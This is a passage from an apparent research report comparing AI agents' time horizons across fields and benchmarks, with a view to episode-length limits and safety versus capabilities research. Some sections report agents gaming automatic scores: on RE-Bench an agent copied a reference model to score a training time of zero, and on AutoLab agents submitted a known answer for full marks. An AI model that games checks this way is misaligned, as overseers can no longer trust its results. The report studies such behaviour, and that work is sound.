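To estimate the loss from a given limit, a study would need four things for each field:

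- the agent's success rate at several task lengths on both sides of the limit, which also gives the horizon and the slope;
- the share of the field's working hours in tasks of each length;
- the share of the long work that agents can split, and how often the split version succeeds compared with the whole;
- the time that each handover takes.

Researchers could also limit the episode length of real agents and record which tasks the agents fail to finish, but applying the result to a whole field would still require knowing the field's mix of tasks.

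The formula can use observed success rates directly, which is safer than relying on a fitted curve. If a limit falls on the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, between about 2 and 30 minutes, a curve with a single slope could misjudge how much work lies just above the limit. A study that needs slopes may do better to estimate one per field and apply it to every model, because METR found that a shared slope predicted results on unseen task families better than separate slopes for each model.

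Slopes in everyday use may differ greatly from those in tests. Anthropic (2026) had Claude review a million consumer conversations and a million business transcripts to judge whether each task succeeded and how long it would have taken a person. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, success in the business data fell only from about 60% on tasks under one hour to about 45% on tasks over five hours. If typical tasks in those two groups would take a person half an hour and eight hours, the slope is about 0.15. At that slope, the weaker field would lose 55% under the equal mix, close to the 60% it would lose if the agent never failed.

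However, Anthropic's figures don't describe an agent working alone. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the success rate fell to 50% on tasks of about 2 hours in METR's tests, 3.5 hours in the business data and 19 hours in consumer conversations. Anthropic attributes the difference to users breaking tasks into steps, correcting Claude along the way and bringing it tasks they expect to work. The 19-hour figure therefore already includes some of the benefit of splitting tasks, and adding a separate allowance for splitting would count that benefit twice.

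The task-length mix has to come from outside the test suite. METR mostly makes tasks that current models can't do but that models might manage in a year or two, as Kwa explains in his note for METR. That is sensible for tracking progress, but it doesn't measure how researchers spend their weeks.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that records how researchers divide their time between activities, mainly to show how AI changes their work and how much time they spend checking AI's output. If the records also showed when each task began and ended, they would provide the mix of task lengths. The paper separately asks companies to compare AI's progress on safety and capabilities tasks, and to report time horizons wherever there is data on how long the tasks take people.

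Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks at AI companies, from choosing what to work on to reporting findings, and rates how far AI has automated each one. A study could start from this list and survey safety and capabilities researchers on how many hours they spend on each task and how long a typical instance takes.

Records of what researchers hand to AI agents are easier to collect, but they would give the wrong mix of work. They would leave out work that nobody yet trusts an agent with, and the mix would change with each new model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorted the output of OpenAI's agents using Epoch AI's list and found that high-level planning was still a minimal part of it, and that researchers were delegating longer tasks over time.

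### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives every working hour equal weight. A 16-hour investigation that reveals a dangerous flaw might be worth more than a hundred routine hours. If so, losing a few hours of such work would greatly reduce the value of the research. Researchers also can't assume that success rates correlate with value. Kwa notes that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not correlate with how often a model succeeded at it.

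It also ignores bottlenecks. If a long analysis has to determine which short experiments are worth running, a limit that blocks the analysis also stalls the experiments. OpenAI expects that the tasks AI automates least will take up more of researchers' effort and, along with computing power, become the important bottlenecks.

The result can reverse when human labour is a bottleneck. Suppose people do whatever the agents don't complete, and only their time limits a field's progress. In the stronger field of the example, the two-hour limit raises the human share of the work from 37% to 67%, so research slows by 44%. In the weaker field with more long tasks, the human share rises from 70% to 89%, so research slows by only 21%. The weaker field loses a larger share of its AI work but slows down less because it depended less on AI to begin with. The loss formula is a better guide to a future in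 which agents do nearly all the research and there are too few people to fill the gaps.

People spend time steering agents even when the agents succeed. OpenAI reports that people intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully. Kwa warns that a model needing half as many interventions may not halve the human time required, because its failures tend to be more complicated. An episode limit could add to this work if a person has to divide each project and check every handover. It could also make checking easier, since each piece is short. The effect on either field depends on how long its researchers need to judge unfinished work.

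## Time horizons already compared across kinds of work

By mid-2025, METR had measured time horizons only on software and research tasks. To find out whether AI models had similar horizons in other kinds of work, METR estimated them for science questions, mathematics contests, competitive programming, operating a computer and driving a car in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*. It used nine existing benchmarks and ran almost no new tests. It chose benchmarks whose tasks it could rate by how long they take humans and for which many leading models had published scores.

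### Working back from a published score

METR normally fits its curve to an agent's result on every task. Some of the nine benchmarks had results for individual tasks, or for groups of tasks split by difficulty, so METR could estimate both the horizon and the slope. Others had only one overall percentage for each model. Many curves fit a single percentage, so METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own tasks. It then looked for the horizon that made the curve's average prediction over all the tasks equal the model's score. For multiple-choice tests, it also allowed for correct guesses.

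The assumed slope can matter a lot. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks take people 4 minutes and the other half take 16. These are the horizons that two invented scores would give:

| Overall score | Horizon if the slope is 0.6 | Horizon if the slope is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours | 38 minutes |

When the model passes about half the tasks, its horizon lies within the range of the benchmark and the slope makes little difference. When it passes nearly all of them, its horizon lies far beyond the longest task, and a wrong slope can triple the estimate. This happened on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems with a slope much steeper than 0.6. Using only overall scores, METR's method gave OpenAI's o4-mini a much longer horizon than the detailed data supported. On METR's own tasks, estimates from overall scores were usually within 25%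 of those from the full method and never off by as much as a factor of two.

Many of the human times were rough too. The AIME, an American school mathematics contest, allows 180 minutes for 15 questions. Thomas Kwa estimated how a contestant should divide that time, assuming that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, METR used estimates for an engineer who already knew the code, whereas the people it times on its own tasks start without that knowledge. On OSWorld, which tests whether a model can operate desktop programs, people had completed only 72% of the tasks, so METR lengthened the times by 38% to allow for the failures, a correction it did not make in its own suite.

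Even so, the largest differences between subjects were too big for errors of this kind to explain:

| Subject | Best models' horizon in 2025 | Time for the horizon to double |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions, mathematics contests | Roughly 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |

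These horizons are now far out of date, but the comparison is still useful. Models released at the same time could do work lasting an hour or two in one subject and only a minute or two in another. Models were improving at operating a computer about as fast as they were in the intellectual subjects, but METR estimated that their computer-use horizons were about two years behind.

The gap may have had more to do with the models' tools than with their understanding. The OSWorld paper attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which can make a model fail even when it knows which button to press. METR doubted that this was the whole explanation, because models also did badly on WebArena, where they can read a web page's underlying structure instead of looking at an image. A comparison of safety and capabilities research could have the same problem. If an interpretability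 task required an agent to read plots while a training task required only reading numbers, the difference in scores might reflect how well the agent reads plots.

The ratio may also exaggerate the difference in ability. Dividing 100 minutes by 40 to 100 gives a horizon of 1 to 2.5 minutes, which is near the bottom of the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's tasks. If computer tasks have a similar stretch, models needed less improvement to catch up than the ratio suggests.

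None of the nine benchmarks consisted of safety research. METR's own suite includes some cybersecurity tasks, but the study didn't report results for them separately. METR also expected all the benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same subjects. Benchmark tasks nearly always take few resources to run and score, which makes it easy for developers to train models on similar tasks.

### Measures of length that did not track difficulty

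A time horizon is only useful if longer tasks are harder for the model. On Video-MME, a benchmark of questions about videos of different lengths, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If we treat these groups as 1 minute and 45 minutes long and ignore lucky guesses, the slope is about 0.14, well below the 0.25 that METR requires. METR extended the trend and calculated that the model would fall below 50% only on videos longer than 1,000 minutes, which would be a very poor measure of its abilities.

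A video's length is an imperfect measure of the time a person needs to answer a question about it, since people can skip through a video. METR also tested whether irrelevant footage was hiding the effect of length by running GPT-4o-mini on the 3,000 questions of CG-Bench, a benchmark that marks the parts of each video needed for the answer. Length had little or no effect even when METR counted only the relevant footage. Each doubling of that footage lowered the success rate by 0.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3).

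METR suspects that questions about longer videos don't take more steps to answer. A question about an hour of footage may still depend on only two or three moments in it. In a long software task, by contrast, the agent has to get many steps right in a row.

The price of the freelance jobs in SWE-Lancer was no better as a measure of difficulty. This surprised METR, because the jobs seem to need much the same skills as its own software tasks. METR recommended reporting the share of jobs completed, or the share of the money earned, rather than calculating a horizon in dollars.

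Research has similar stand-ins for length that could mislead. An agent might use the same script to search a million recorded model activations for a pattern as to search a thousand. A training run that occupies a thousand processors for three weeks might take a researcher an hour to set up. If a study rated safety tasks by the amount of data and capabilities tasks by the length of the training run, neither rating would show how much skilled work the agent had to do.

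### METR's longer and more open-ended tasks

METR's 2025 comparison covered different subjects, but nearly all the tasks had answers that a program could check. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues extended METR's measurements to much longer tasks and to research tasks that call for judgment. They estimated that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 4.9 months). In its January revision of the task suite, METR (2026) had estimated a much slower long-run trend, with time horizons doubling every 196 days, or just over six months, since 2019.

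At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, but the range is from about fivefold to about fiftyfold across the interval. METR also estimated how long the new tasks would take people, and errors in those estimates add to the uncertainty about the horizons themselves.

The faster horizons grow, the less time a given gap between fields represents. Suppose agents' horizon in safety research were a quarter of their horizon in capabilities research, and both doubled every 3.6 months. Safety research would then be about seven months behind, and a fiftyfold gap would put it about 20 months behind. A study that tested one field with a newer model than the other would also find a gap where none existed, since a model released 3.6 months later would typically have twice the horizon.

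Trends in time horizons are easier to estimate than the horizons themselves. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's data, a systematic error in human completion times as large as the typical difference between two people shifted horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but barely changed doubling times. It may therefore be easier to tell in which field AI is improving faster than in which it has the longer horizon. However, an episode limit depends on what agents can do now.

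Kinniment and colleagues also found that, among tasks that take people equally long, models did worse on the costlier ones and showed worse judgment than experts where feedback was slow or unclear. An agent's time horizon therefore depends on which tasks of each length a suite contains. Bowkis and colleagues argue that slow or unclear feedback is more common in alignment research, though nobody has yet measured how much more common. If they are right, agents should have a shorter time horizon there.

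Two of METR's new tasks illustrate what METR meant by judgment. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, METR staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

The results on evaluation design were improving, however. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models had been "clearly below the bar". The newer rating is hard to reconcile with the verdict that none of the designs was useful, unless the bar was lower than usefulness. Neither rating can be converted into a time horizon, because that would require designs for evaluations of several lengths, with human designers scored in the same way. Matt Putz, one of the researchers,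 expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has welcomed the new tasks, was not surprised that models fell short on them.

An earlier test found a similar weakness. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, including some based on research and development. The model solved tasks that no public model METR had previously tested could solve, and METR could not find an upper limit to its abilities. On a more open-ended research task, however, the model chose poor measures of success and misjudged which information was important. This was a single task that METR did not match in length with the software tasks, so it illustrates the weakness but doesn't show how large it is.

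How developers train models may partly explain this. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check answers immediately, as in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in those two subjects. It did not find an acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, though it had too little data from before reasoning models to rule one out. Epoch AI suggested that recent training has not focused on the benchmark's format, which gives models no outside tools. Capabilities research is about machine learning, so it may not automatically benefit from faster progress in programming.

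### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate

In a September 2026 report, OpenAI studied the work its researchers give to coding agents. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded. Success rates generally rose in several of these groups from January to July. The report counts anyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build its computing systems.

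In November, OpenAI reported that agents succeeded without human intervention on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and on 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. The rate for the two-to-four-hour tasks had been 23% in March.

These two percentages are enough to estimate a rough horizon. If we place the groups at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of their ranges on a log scale, METR's formula gives a slope of 0.46 and a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes. The 80% horizon is about 16 minutes, but it is extrapolated from tasks at least seven times as long, so it depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

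The same calculation gives a rough growth rate. If the slope was also 0.46 in March, the rise from 23% to 46% corresponds to 2.3 doublings of the horizon in seven months, or about one every three months, which is close to METR's trend. However, researchers may have delegated different tasks in October than in March, so some of the change could come from the tasks rather than the agents.

Researchers' choices about what to delegate could raise or lower the success rate. The rate will be high if they give agents only jobs the agents are likely to manage. It may stay flat if they give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, which OpenAI's researchers increasingly do. If safety researchers were more cautious than capabilities researchers, perhaps because an undetected mistake would be worse, their agents could have a higher success rate only because they received easier work.

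OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This is reasonable for estimating a success rate, but it removes much of the work that depends on judgment. For example, researchers can check whether an agent has fixed a broken experiment, but its explanation of why a model behaves deceptively could stay in dispute for months. OpenAI's success rates are likely to reflect performance on checkable research better than on conceptual research, even though all the tasks came from real work.

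Agents can do much more with human help. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim is compatible with a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours, because the rate covers only work done without intervention. A comparison between fields would have to treat help the same way in both.

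The success rate also depends on the activity. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model for its users. If the tasks in both groups were equally long and the slope was 0.46, these rates would imply a 39-fold difference in horizon. That is about as large as the smallest gap METR found in 2025 between operating a computer and the intellectual subjects, even though both activities here are part of the ordinary work of one AI company.

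Monitoring a run mostly means noticing familiar problems. Inference code has to work with a large existing system, and a small mistake can slow it down or break it, but people have written a lot of such code, and tests can catch many of the mistakes. How well agents do evidently depends on more than whether a program can check the result.

### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

The writer Ramez Naam thinks that OpenAI's figures discredit popular forecasts of AI progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared 80% horizons inside OpenAI and Google with horizons he estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. For the same models, the benchmark estimate was 33 times the internal horizon at OpenAI and 41 times the internal horizon at Google. The 2025 forecast *AI 2027* gave horizons more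 than 110 times as long as the internal ones at both companies.

He also compared the two companies' internal horizons with that of the leading models available on 1 September 2026, for which the index implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. This was 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times his estimate for Google, so the internal horizons were about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes implied by its two published success rates.

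Naam explains the gap by saying that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can judge, while real work is messier. Newsroom America says OpenAI also reported that its models did worse on employees' tasks than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. The rise in OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests faster growth, but it covers a longer period and concerns a success rate nearer 50%. An agent can improve quickly on long tasks while still making occasional mistakes on short ones, and those mistakes hold down its 80% horizon.

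One of the three objections Naam discusses is that ECI may be a poor basis for the comparison. It was not designed to measure hours, and converting it gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, beyond the 16 hours above which METR considers its own measurements unreliable. Using 50% horizons would also shrink the gap, though it would still be very large. With METR's average slope, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 132 hours, about 60 times the 2 hours 13 minutes calculated from OpenAI's figures.

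Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Such a lead could help explain why the leading models' horizon is so much longer than those inside the other two companies. It can't explain the 33-fold gap, because Naam compared benchmark and internal horizons for the same models to get that figure. Naam criticises Anthropic for not publishing comparable data.

The last objection is that researchers sometimes delegate impossible tasks, such as finding a bug that doesn't exist, and these don't measure an agent's ability. If 10% of delegated tasks at every length were impossible, excluding them would raise OpenAI's 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 26. If 30% were impossible, the horizon would rise to about 1 hour 18 minutes, which is still only a twentieth of 26.7 hours. Impossible tasks could explain much of the gap only if they were very common, and even then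 they wouldn't explain all of it.

Differences in how people rate task length may matter as much. OpenAI describes task length only as the estimated time a human would take. If that human is an OpenAI researcher who knows the code, the estimates will be much shorter than those from METR's baseliners. A difference as large as the one Kwa and colleagues found between maintainers and contractors would explain much of the 33-fold gap without any difference in the agents' abilities.

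The standard for success probably differs as well. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that maintainers would have rejected about half of recent AI agents' software repairs that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. If an agent passes the tests on 80% of tasks of some length, but a maintainer would accept only half of those repairs, its success rate drops to 40%. With a slope of 0.6, that drop is equivalent to making its horizon eight times shorter. METR adds that the agents might have done better with more careful prompting or feedback from people, so the finding doesn't mean that half of their work was worthless.

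Naam is right that a benchmark horizon is a poor estimate of how long agents can work unaided inside a company, but his ratios are less reliable as a measure of how much benchmarks overstate that time. The internal horizons of 9 to 12 minutes also fall in a range where success on METR's tasks changes little with task length. If the same is true of delegated tasks, a small increase in success could considerably shrink the gap between internal and benchmark horizons.

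The gap is a reason to draw safety and capabilities tasks from the same kind of source when comparing the two fields. A horizon measured on public machine-learning benchmarks could be dozens of times longer than one measured on a safety team's daily work, even if agents were equally good at both kinds of research.

### Comparisons by purpose

Researchers have compared AI performance by subject, task cost, feedback quality and research activity. None of the results above compares work meant to make AI systems safer with work meant to make them more capable.

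METR's evaluation-design task comes close to such a comparison. METR tests whether AI systems are dangerous, and designing evaluations is part of its daily work, so the task could count as safety research. Its other task, judging philosophical arguments, uses a skill that conceptual alignment research requires. But METR included both tasks because they are relevant to automating AI research in general, and a company could use a well-designed evaluation to make its models more capable. METR also didn't include a matching pair of capabilities tasks with equally slow or unclear feedback. The models' poor results could therefore come from the kind of judgment involved, and they don't show how the models would do on equally unclear questions in capabilities research, such as which new training method to pursue.

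OpenAI has more of the necessary data. It tallies its researchers' effort by research area, including safety and alignment, and classifies agents' tasks by outcome and estimated human time. However, the September report gives no success rates by area, and these can't be inferred from the tally of effort. Heavy use of agents by safety researchers could mean that the agents were good at safety research or that they needed many attempts.

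Success rates by activity are also not enough to calculate success rates by field. Suppose that two fields delegate only monitoring and inference coding, and that agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference coding tasks in both. If monitoring makes up 60% of the tasks in one field and 40% in the other, the overall success rates will be 57% and 47%. The ten-point difference comes entirely from the mix of activities. A real difference between the fields could also disappear from the averages if the field where agents are weaker delegated more monitoring.

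OpenAI could get much closer to an answer by publishing success rates for each area, broken down by activity and by human time. Readers could then check whether agents debug a deception experiment as reliably as a pre-training experiment of the same length. The result would still depend on which tasks each group of researchers chose to delegate, and on how many tasks OpenAI left out because their outcome was uncertain. If it left out 10% of the capabilities tasks and 40% of the safety tasks, similar success rates on the rest would be weak evidence that agents are equally reliable across the two fields as a whole.

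## RE-Bench, MLE-bench and other benchmarks of capabilities research

Several public benchmarks test how well AI agents do capabilities research. Most give an agent a machine-learning problem and score the result automatically, but few record how long humans take on the same problem, which is needed to calculate a time horizon.

### RE-Bench

METR released RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) in 2024 to test how well agents do the engineering side of machine-learning research. In each of its seven tasks, a person or an agent tries to maximize a score.

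An RE-Bench task has no natural length, because a person can stop early with a modest score or keep working for a better one. Suppose experts typically score 0.4 after two hours and 0.7 after eight. The task is then two hours long if the pass mark is 0.4 and eight hours long if it is 0.7. METR rates all seven tasks at eight hours. It also scores each run as pass or fail, so a run that narrowly misses the pass mark counts the same as one that achieves nothing.

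Comparing scores at several time budgets avoids having to choose a pass mark. In a July 2026 note on measuring how well agents optimise, METR (2026) noted that agents beat people on RE-Bench at small budgets and lost to them at large ones. The same happened on PaperBench (2025), in which agents try to replicate published AI research. METR thought this still described agents well in 2026, even though Claude Opus 4.6 had done unusually well on the RE-Bench tasks.

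An automatic score can also reward an agent for avoiding the work. One RE-Bench task rewards a short training time, provided the finished model meets certain criteria. *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with METR researcher Neev Parikh, describes an agent that altered a reference model and copied it over instead of training anything. The result met all the criteria with a training time of zero.

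### MLE-bench

OpenAI's MLE-bench has many more tasks but no timed human attempts. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) selected its 75 tasks from 5,673 finished competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a dataset. The tasks include identifying whales, predicting volcanic eruptions and detecting fractures in neck scans.

An agent gets the instructions, the data, a graphics processor and up to 24 hours. It trains a model and submits a file of predictions. It can use a tool to check the file's format, but not to see the score. Afterwards, a grading program scores the predictions on hidden data and calculates where they would have ranked among the original contestants' entries.

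MLE-bench's main result is the share of competitions in which the agent would have won a medal. The cutoffs for medals depend on how many teams entered. With 1,000 teams or more, the top 10% get at least a bronze and the top 5% get at least a silver. Gold goes to the top ten teams, plus one more for every 500 that entered. With fewer than 250 teams, the top 40% get at least a bronze.

A medal shows how well a team did but not how long it worked. Contestants often have weeks or months, and two teams with the same rank may have spent very different amounts of time. Ranks also depend on who else entered. Agents have the advantage of methods invented after many of the competitions ended.

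Chan and colleagues did estimate how long an experienced engineer would need today, and sorted the competitions into three bands. These are the medal rates of two OpenAI models, both using AIDE, agent software built for Kaggle competitions:

| Engineer's estimated time | Competitions | o1-preview | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 hours | 22 | 34% | 19% |
| 2 to 10 hours | 38 | 9% | 3% |
| Over 10 hours | 15 | 10% | 6% |

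Success falls sharply after the first band and then stops falling, so the estimated time is only a loose guide to difficulty. The estimates are also for a "sensible solution" and exclude model training time. A sensible solution may fall well short of a medal, so a horizon based on these bands is too short because it combines the time needed for a sensible solution with the success rate for winning a medal.

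METR's method for working back from an overall score still gives a rough idea. If we place the bands at 1, 4.5 and 20 hours and assume METR's average slope of 0.6, the scores on the full benchmark imply these horizons:

| Agent | Date | Competitions with a medal | Rough 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview with AIDE | October 2024 | 16.9% | Half an hour |
| FM Agent | October 2025 | 43.6% | Just under 3 hours |
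| Gemini 3 | February 2026 | 64.4% | Just under 9 hours |

The second score comes from *The FM Agent* (2025), which describes an agent system built for research problems. The third comes from an online summary, *AI R&D Automation*. The agents used different software, so the growth in the last column reflects better tools as well as better models.

*EurekAgent* (June 2026) reports a higher medal rate, 85.71%, but on only part of the benchmark. The agent won medals in six of seven competitions, all from the easiest band. It attempted each one once, so one more failure would have lowered the rate to 71%.

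Newer models may also have been trained on descriptions of the winning solutions. Chan and colleagues tested GPT-4o for this by rewriting every competition's description to make the competition hard to recognise. Its medal rate hardly changed, going from 8.5% with the original descriptions to 8.4% with the rewritten ones. They could not guarantee the same for later models.

### Many short attempts in place of a long one

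On tasks with automatic scores, a developer can run an agent many times and keep the best result. If each attempt has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With a 10% chance per attempt, seven attempts are more likely than not to include a success. With a 1% chance, it takes 69.

This could mean that an episode limit hinders some research very little. A developer could replace one eight-hour search for a faster training method with four independent two-hour searches and keep the fastest result. Nothing would be lost in handovers, and no plan would carry over from one episode to the next. This works only if a two-hour search has some chance of finding a good answer and someone can quickly tell which answer is best. An agent that needs six hours to understand the problem will fail however many two-hour attempts it gets.

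MLE-bench gives some evidence that several shorter attempts can work better than one long attempt. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of competitions with one 24-hour attempt and in 11.8% with one 100-hour attempt. With six 24-hour attempts, it won a medal at least once in 17.0% of competitions. But the six attempts took up to 144 hours in total, so four would have been a fairer comparison with the 100-hour attempt.

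Reaching 17.0% in practice would also require identifying which of the six attempts earns a medal. The grading program can do this because it has the hidden data, but the agent has to guess from its own tests. In the 100-hour runs, GPT-4o's medal count sometimes fell over time because AIDE replaced a better solution with a worse one.

Repeated attempts helped much less than the formula predicts. If all the competitions had been equally hard for GPT-4o and its attempts independent, six attempts would have won medals in 42% of them. On the same assumptions, eight attempts would have raised o1-preview's rate from 16.9% to 77%, but it rose only to 34.1%. The models kept winning medals in the same competitions and failing in the others, much as agents in METR's suite tend to either always pass a task or always fail it.

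METR explains the pattern by comparing research to picking apples. An agent that can find only some kinds of improvement collects those quickly and then runs out. A second run mostly finds the same ones, while a person can go on to other kinds. This would explain why agents outperform people at small budgets and fall behind at large ones. It also suggests that an episode limit would do little to restrict agents in the work where they are already quick.

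Keeping the best of many scores also favours runs in which the agent got lucky or cheated. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, examined 2,385 records of agents' runs on 15 benchmarks. In AutoLab, a set of research and engineering problems, they found evidence of shortcuts in two-thirds of the tasks. One task was to discover an efficient sorting procedure. The agent submitted the best published procedure, with no sign of having searched for one of its own, and received full marks.

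### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. Contestants have reduced the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. The speedrun is much closer to the work of an AI company than most Kaggle competitions are. Contestants invented the Muon optimiser (a method of adjusting a model during training) for the speedrun, and it is now widely used.

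By April 2026, the contest had 82 records. Four of them credited AI agents, and METR (2026) judged those contributions relatively shallow.

To compare agents with people, METR first estimated how much human work an improvement takes. Two leading contestants said they had spent about 140 hours on six records that together gained 9.8%, or 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind each record from its code, then raised the estimates because the model had underestimated the hours on those six. Both methods suggested roughly 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, that comes to about $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

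METR then defined an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. METR let six models work on a record from March 2026, spending up to $10,000 per run over five days. Each agent could score its work any number of times.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran their solutions. Training times vary slightly from run to run, and the apparent gains had come from lucky runs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with real gains of about 1% and 1.5% respectively.

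Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon was $3,300, which would pay for 22 hours of human work. GPT-5.5's was $2,300, or about 15 hours. These figures depend heavily on the estimate of human effort:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon | Human time at $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 48 minutes |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 22 hours |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 96 hours |

The hours in the last column mark where an agent stops being better value than a person, so they are not time horizons in METR's usual sense. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs, and METR thinks its set-up wasted a lot of computing time. The contestants spent so little on computing that METR left it out of the human cost.

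The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the agents' ideas but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". His favourite was a change by GPT-5.5 to how the program loads its training data. He rejected some ideas as too fragile, such as stopping training as soon as a test reached the target. By his standards, only about half of GPT-5.5's gain and 60% of Opus 4.8's would count.

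Human contestants spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One spent about 20 hours looking at test data and the model's inner workings before finding an idea that gave a 0.7% improvement and was quick to implement. Short episodes might disrupt this kind of search more than they would disrupt the tuning that agents mostly did, because the first 15 hours may produce nothing useful except a vague sense of where to look.

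Longer runs do help newer models. The AI company Prime Intellect runs a version of the contest in which agents try to reach the target in as few training steps as possible. The starting point is 3,290 steps and the record is 2,600. According to Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, Claude Fable 5 reached 3,010 steps after 24 hours and 2,726 after 8.7 days, which closed 41% and then 82% of the gap between the starting point and the record. Claude Opus 5 closed 36% in a day and 54% in 2.9 days.

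Stopping Fable 5 after a day would therefore have halved its gain. But a one-day limit might reduce the gain by less in practice, since a new agent could start from the best program so far. Comparing the 8.7-day run with nine one-day runs, each picking up the code from the one before, would test this. Prime Intellect also found that no run produced a fundamentally new method. The successful changes all resembled ideas already in the research literature.

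A speedrun is less useful as a test once models have learned the answers. When METR started agents from a November 2024 record, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named one that contestants had found after that record. METR left those runs out of its results.

### Inventing new methods

Much of the progress in the speedrun and on Kaggle comes from tuning. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) was designed to test whether agents can invent methods that work more widely. It has 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning. In each task, an agent may change only one part of a system, such as the optimiser, and its method has to work in at least three different settings. The agent can't simply make the model bigger, because the grading program rejects models above a set size.

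Each task comes with at least three methods designed by people, including the best one the researchers could reproduce. On each measure, the worst human method scores 0 and the best scores 50. A task's score is a geometric mean across the settings, so a method that fails badly in one setting can't make up for it in another. The best human methods average 42.6 rather than 50 because different methods score best on different measures.

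Agents could see the code for the human methods and test their own up to three times. These are the scores of three of the five models, with the 12-area average and three of the areas:

| Area | Best human methods | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 areas | 42.6 | 36.0 | 27.8 | 34.9 |
| Optimisation and theory | 41.3 | 50.1 | 45.4 | 42.9 |
| Language models | 43.7 | 35.0 | 34.7 | 43.8 |
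| Trustworthy learning | 45.6 | 27.6 | 39.4 | 33.5 |

Agents beat the human methods in some areas but not overall. The agents used leading models from spring 2026, and stronger ones have come out since. Experts who read the agents' proposals found that most of them recombined parts of the human methods. They also found that new ideas were rare and usually came without a reason why they should work.

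The eight tasks in the last row cover attacks on models, training models to resist those attacks, privacy, and making models forget what they have learned. Much of this could count as safety research. Across all five models, agents averaged 69% of the best human score on these tasks and 70% on the whole benchmark. Opus 4.6 did worse on these tasks than on the whole benchmark, while GPT-5.4 did much better. With only eight tasks, this is weak evidence that agents do about equally well in safety and capabilities research when the job is to raise a score. It does not show whether their time horizons are similar in the two fields, because nobody timed people on the tasks.

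MLS-Bench also tests repeated attempts on harder problems. Lyu and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro make many independent proposals and, separately, improve one proposal over more rounds. Both approaches helped on simpler tasks, but the gains soon levelled off. On a more complex task, neither reached the best human score. When they used an evolutionary search that was given scores from only two of three settings, performance in the third fell. Many short attempts can therefore produce a method that fits the test but generalizes poorly.

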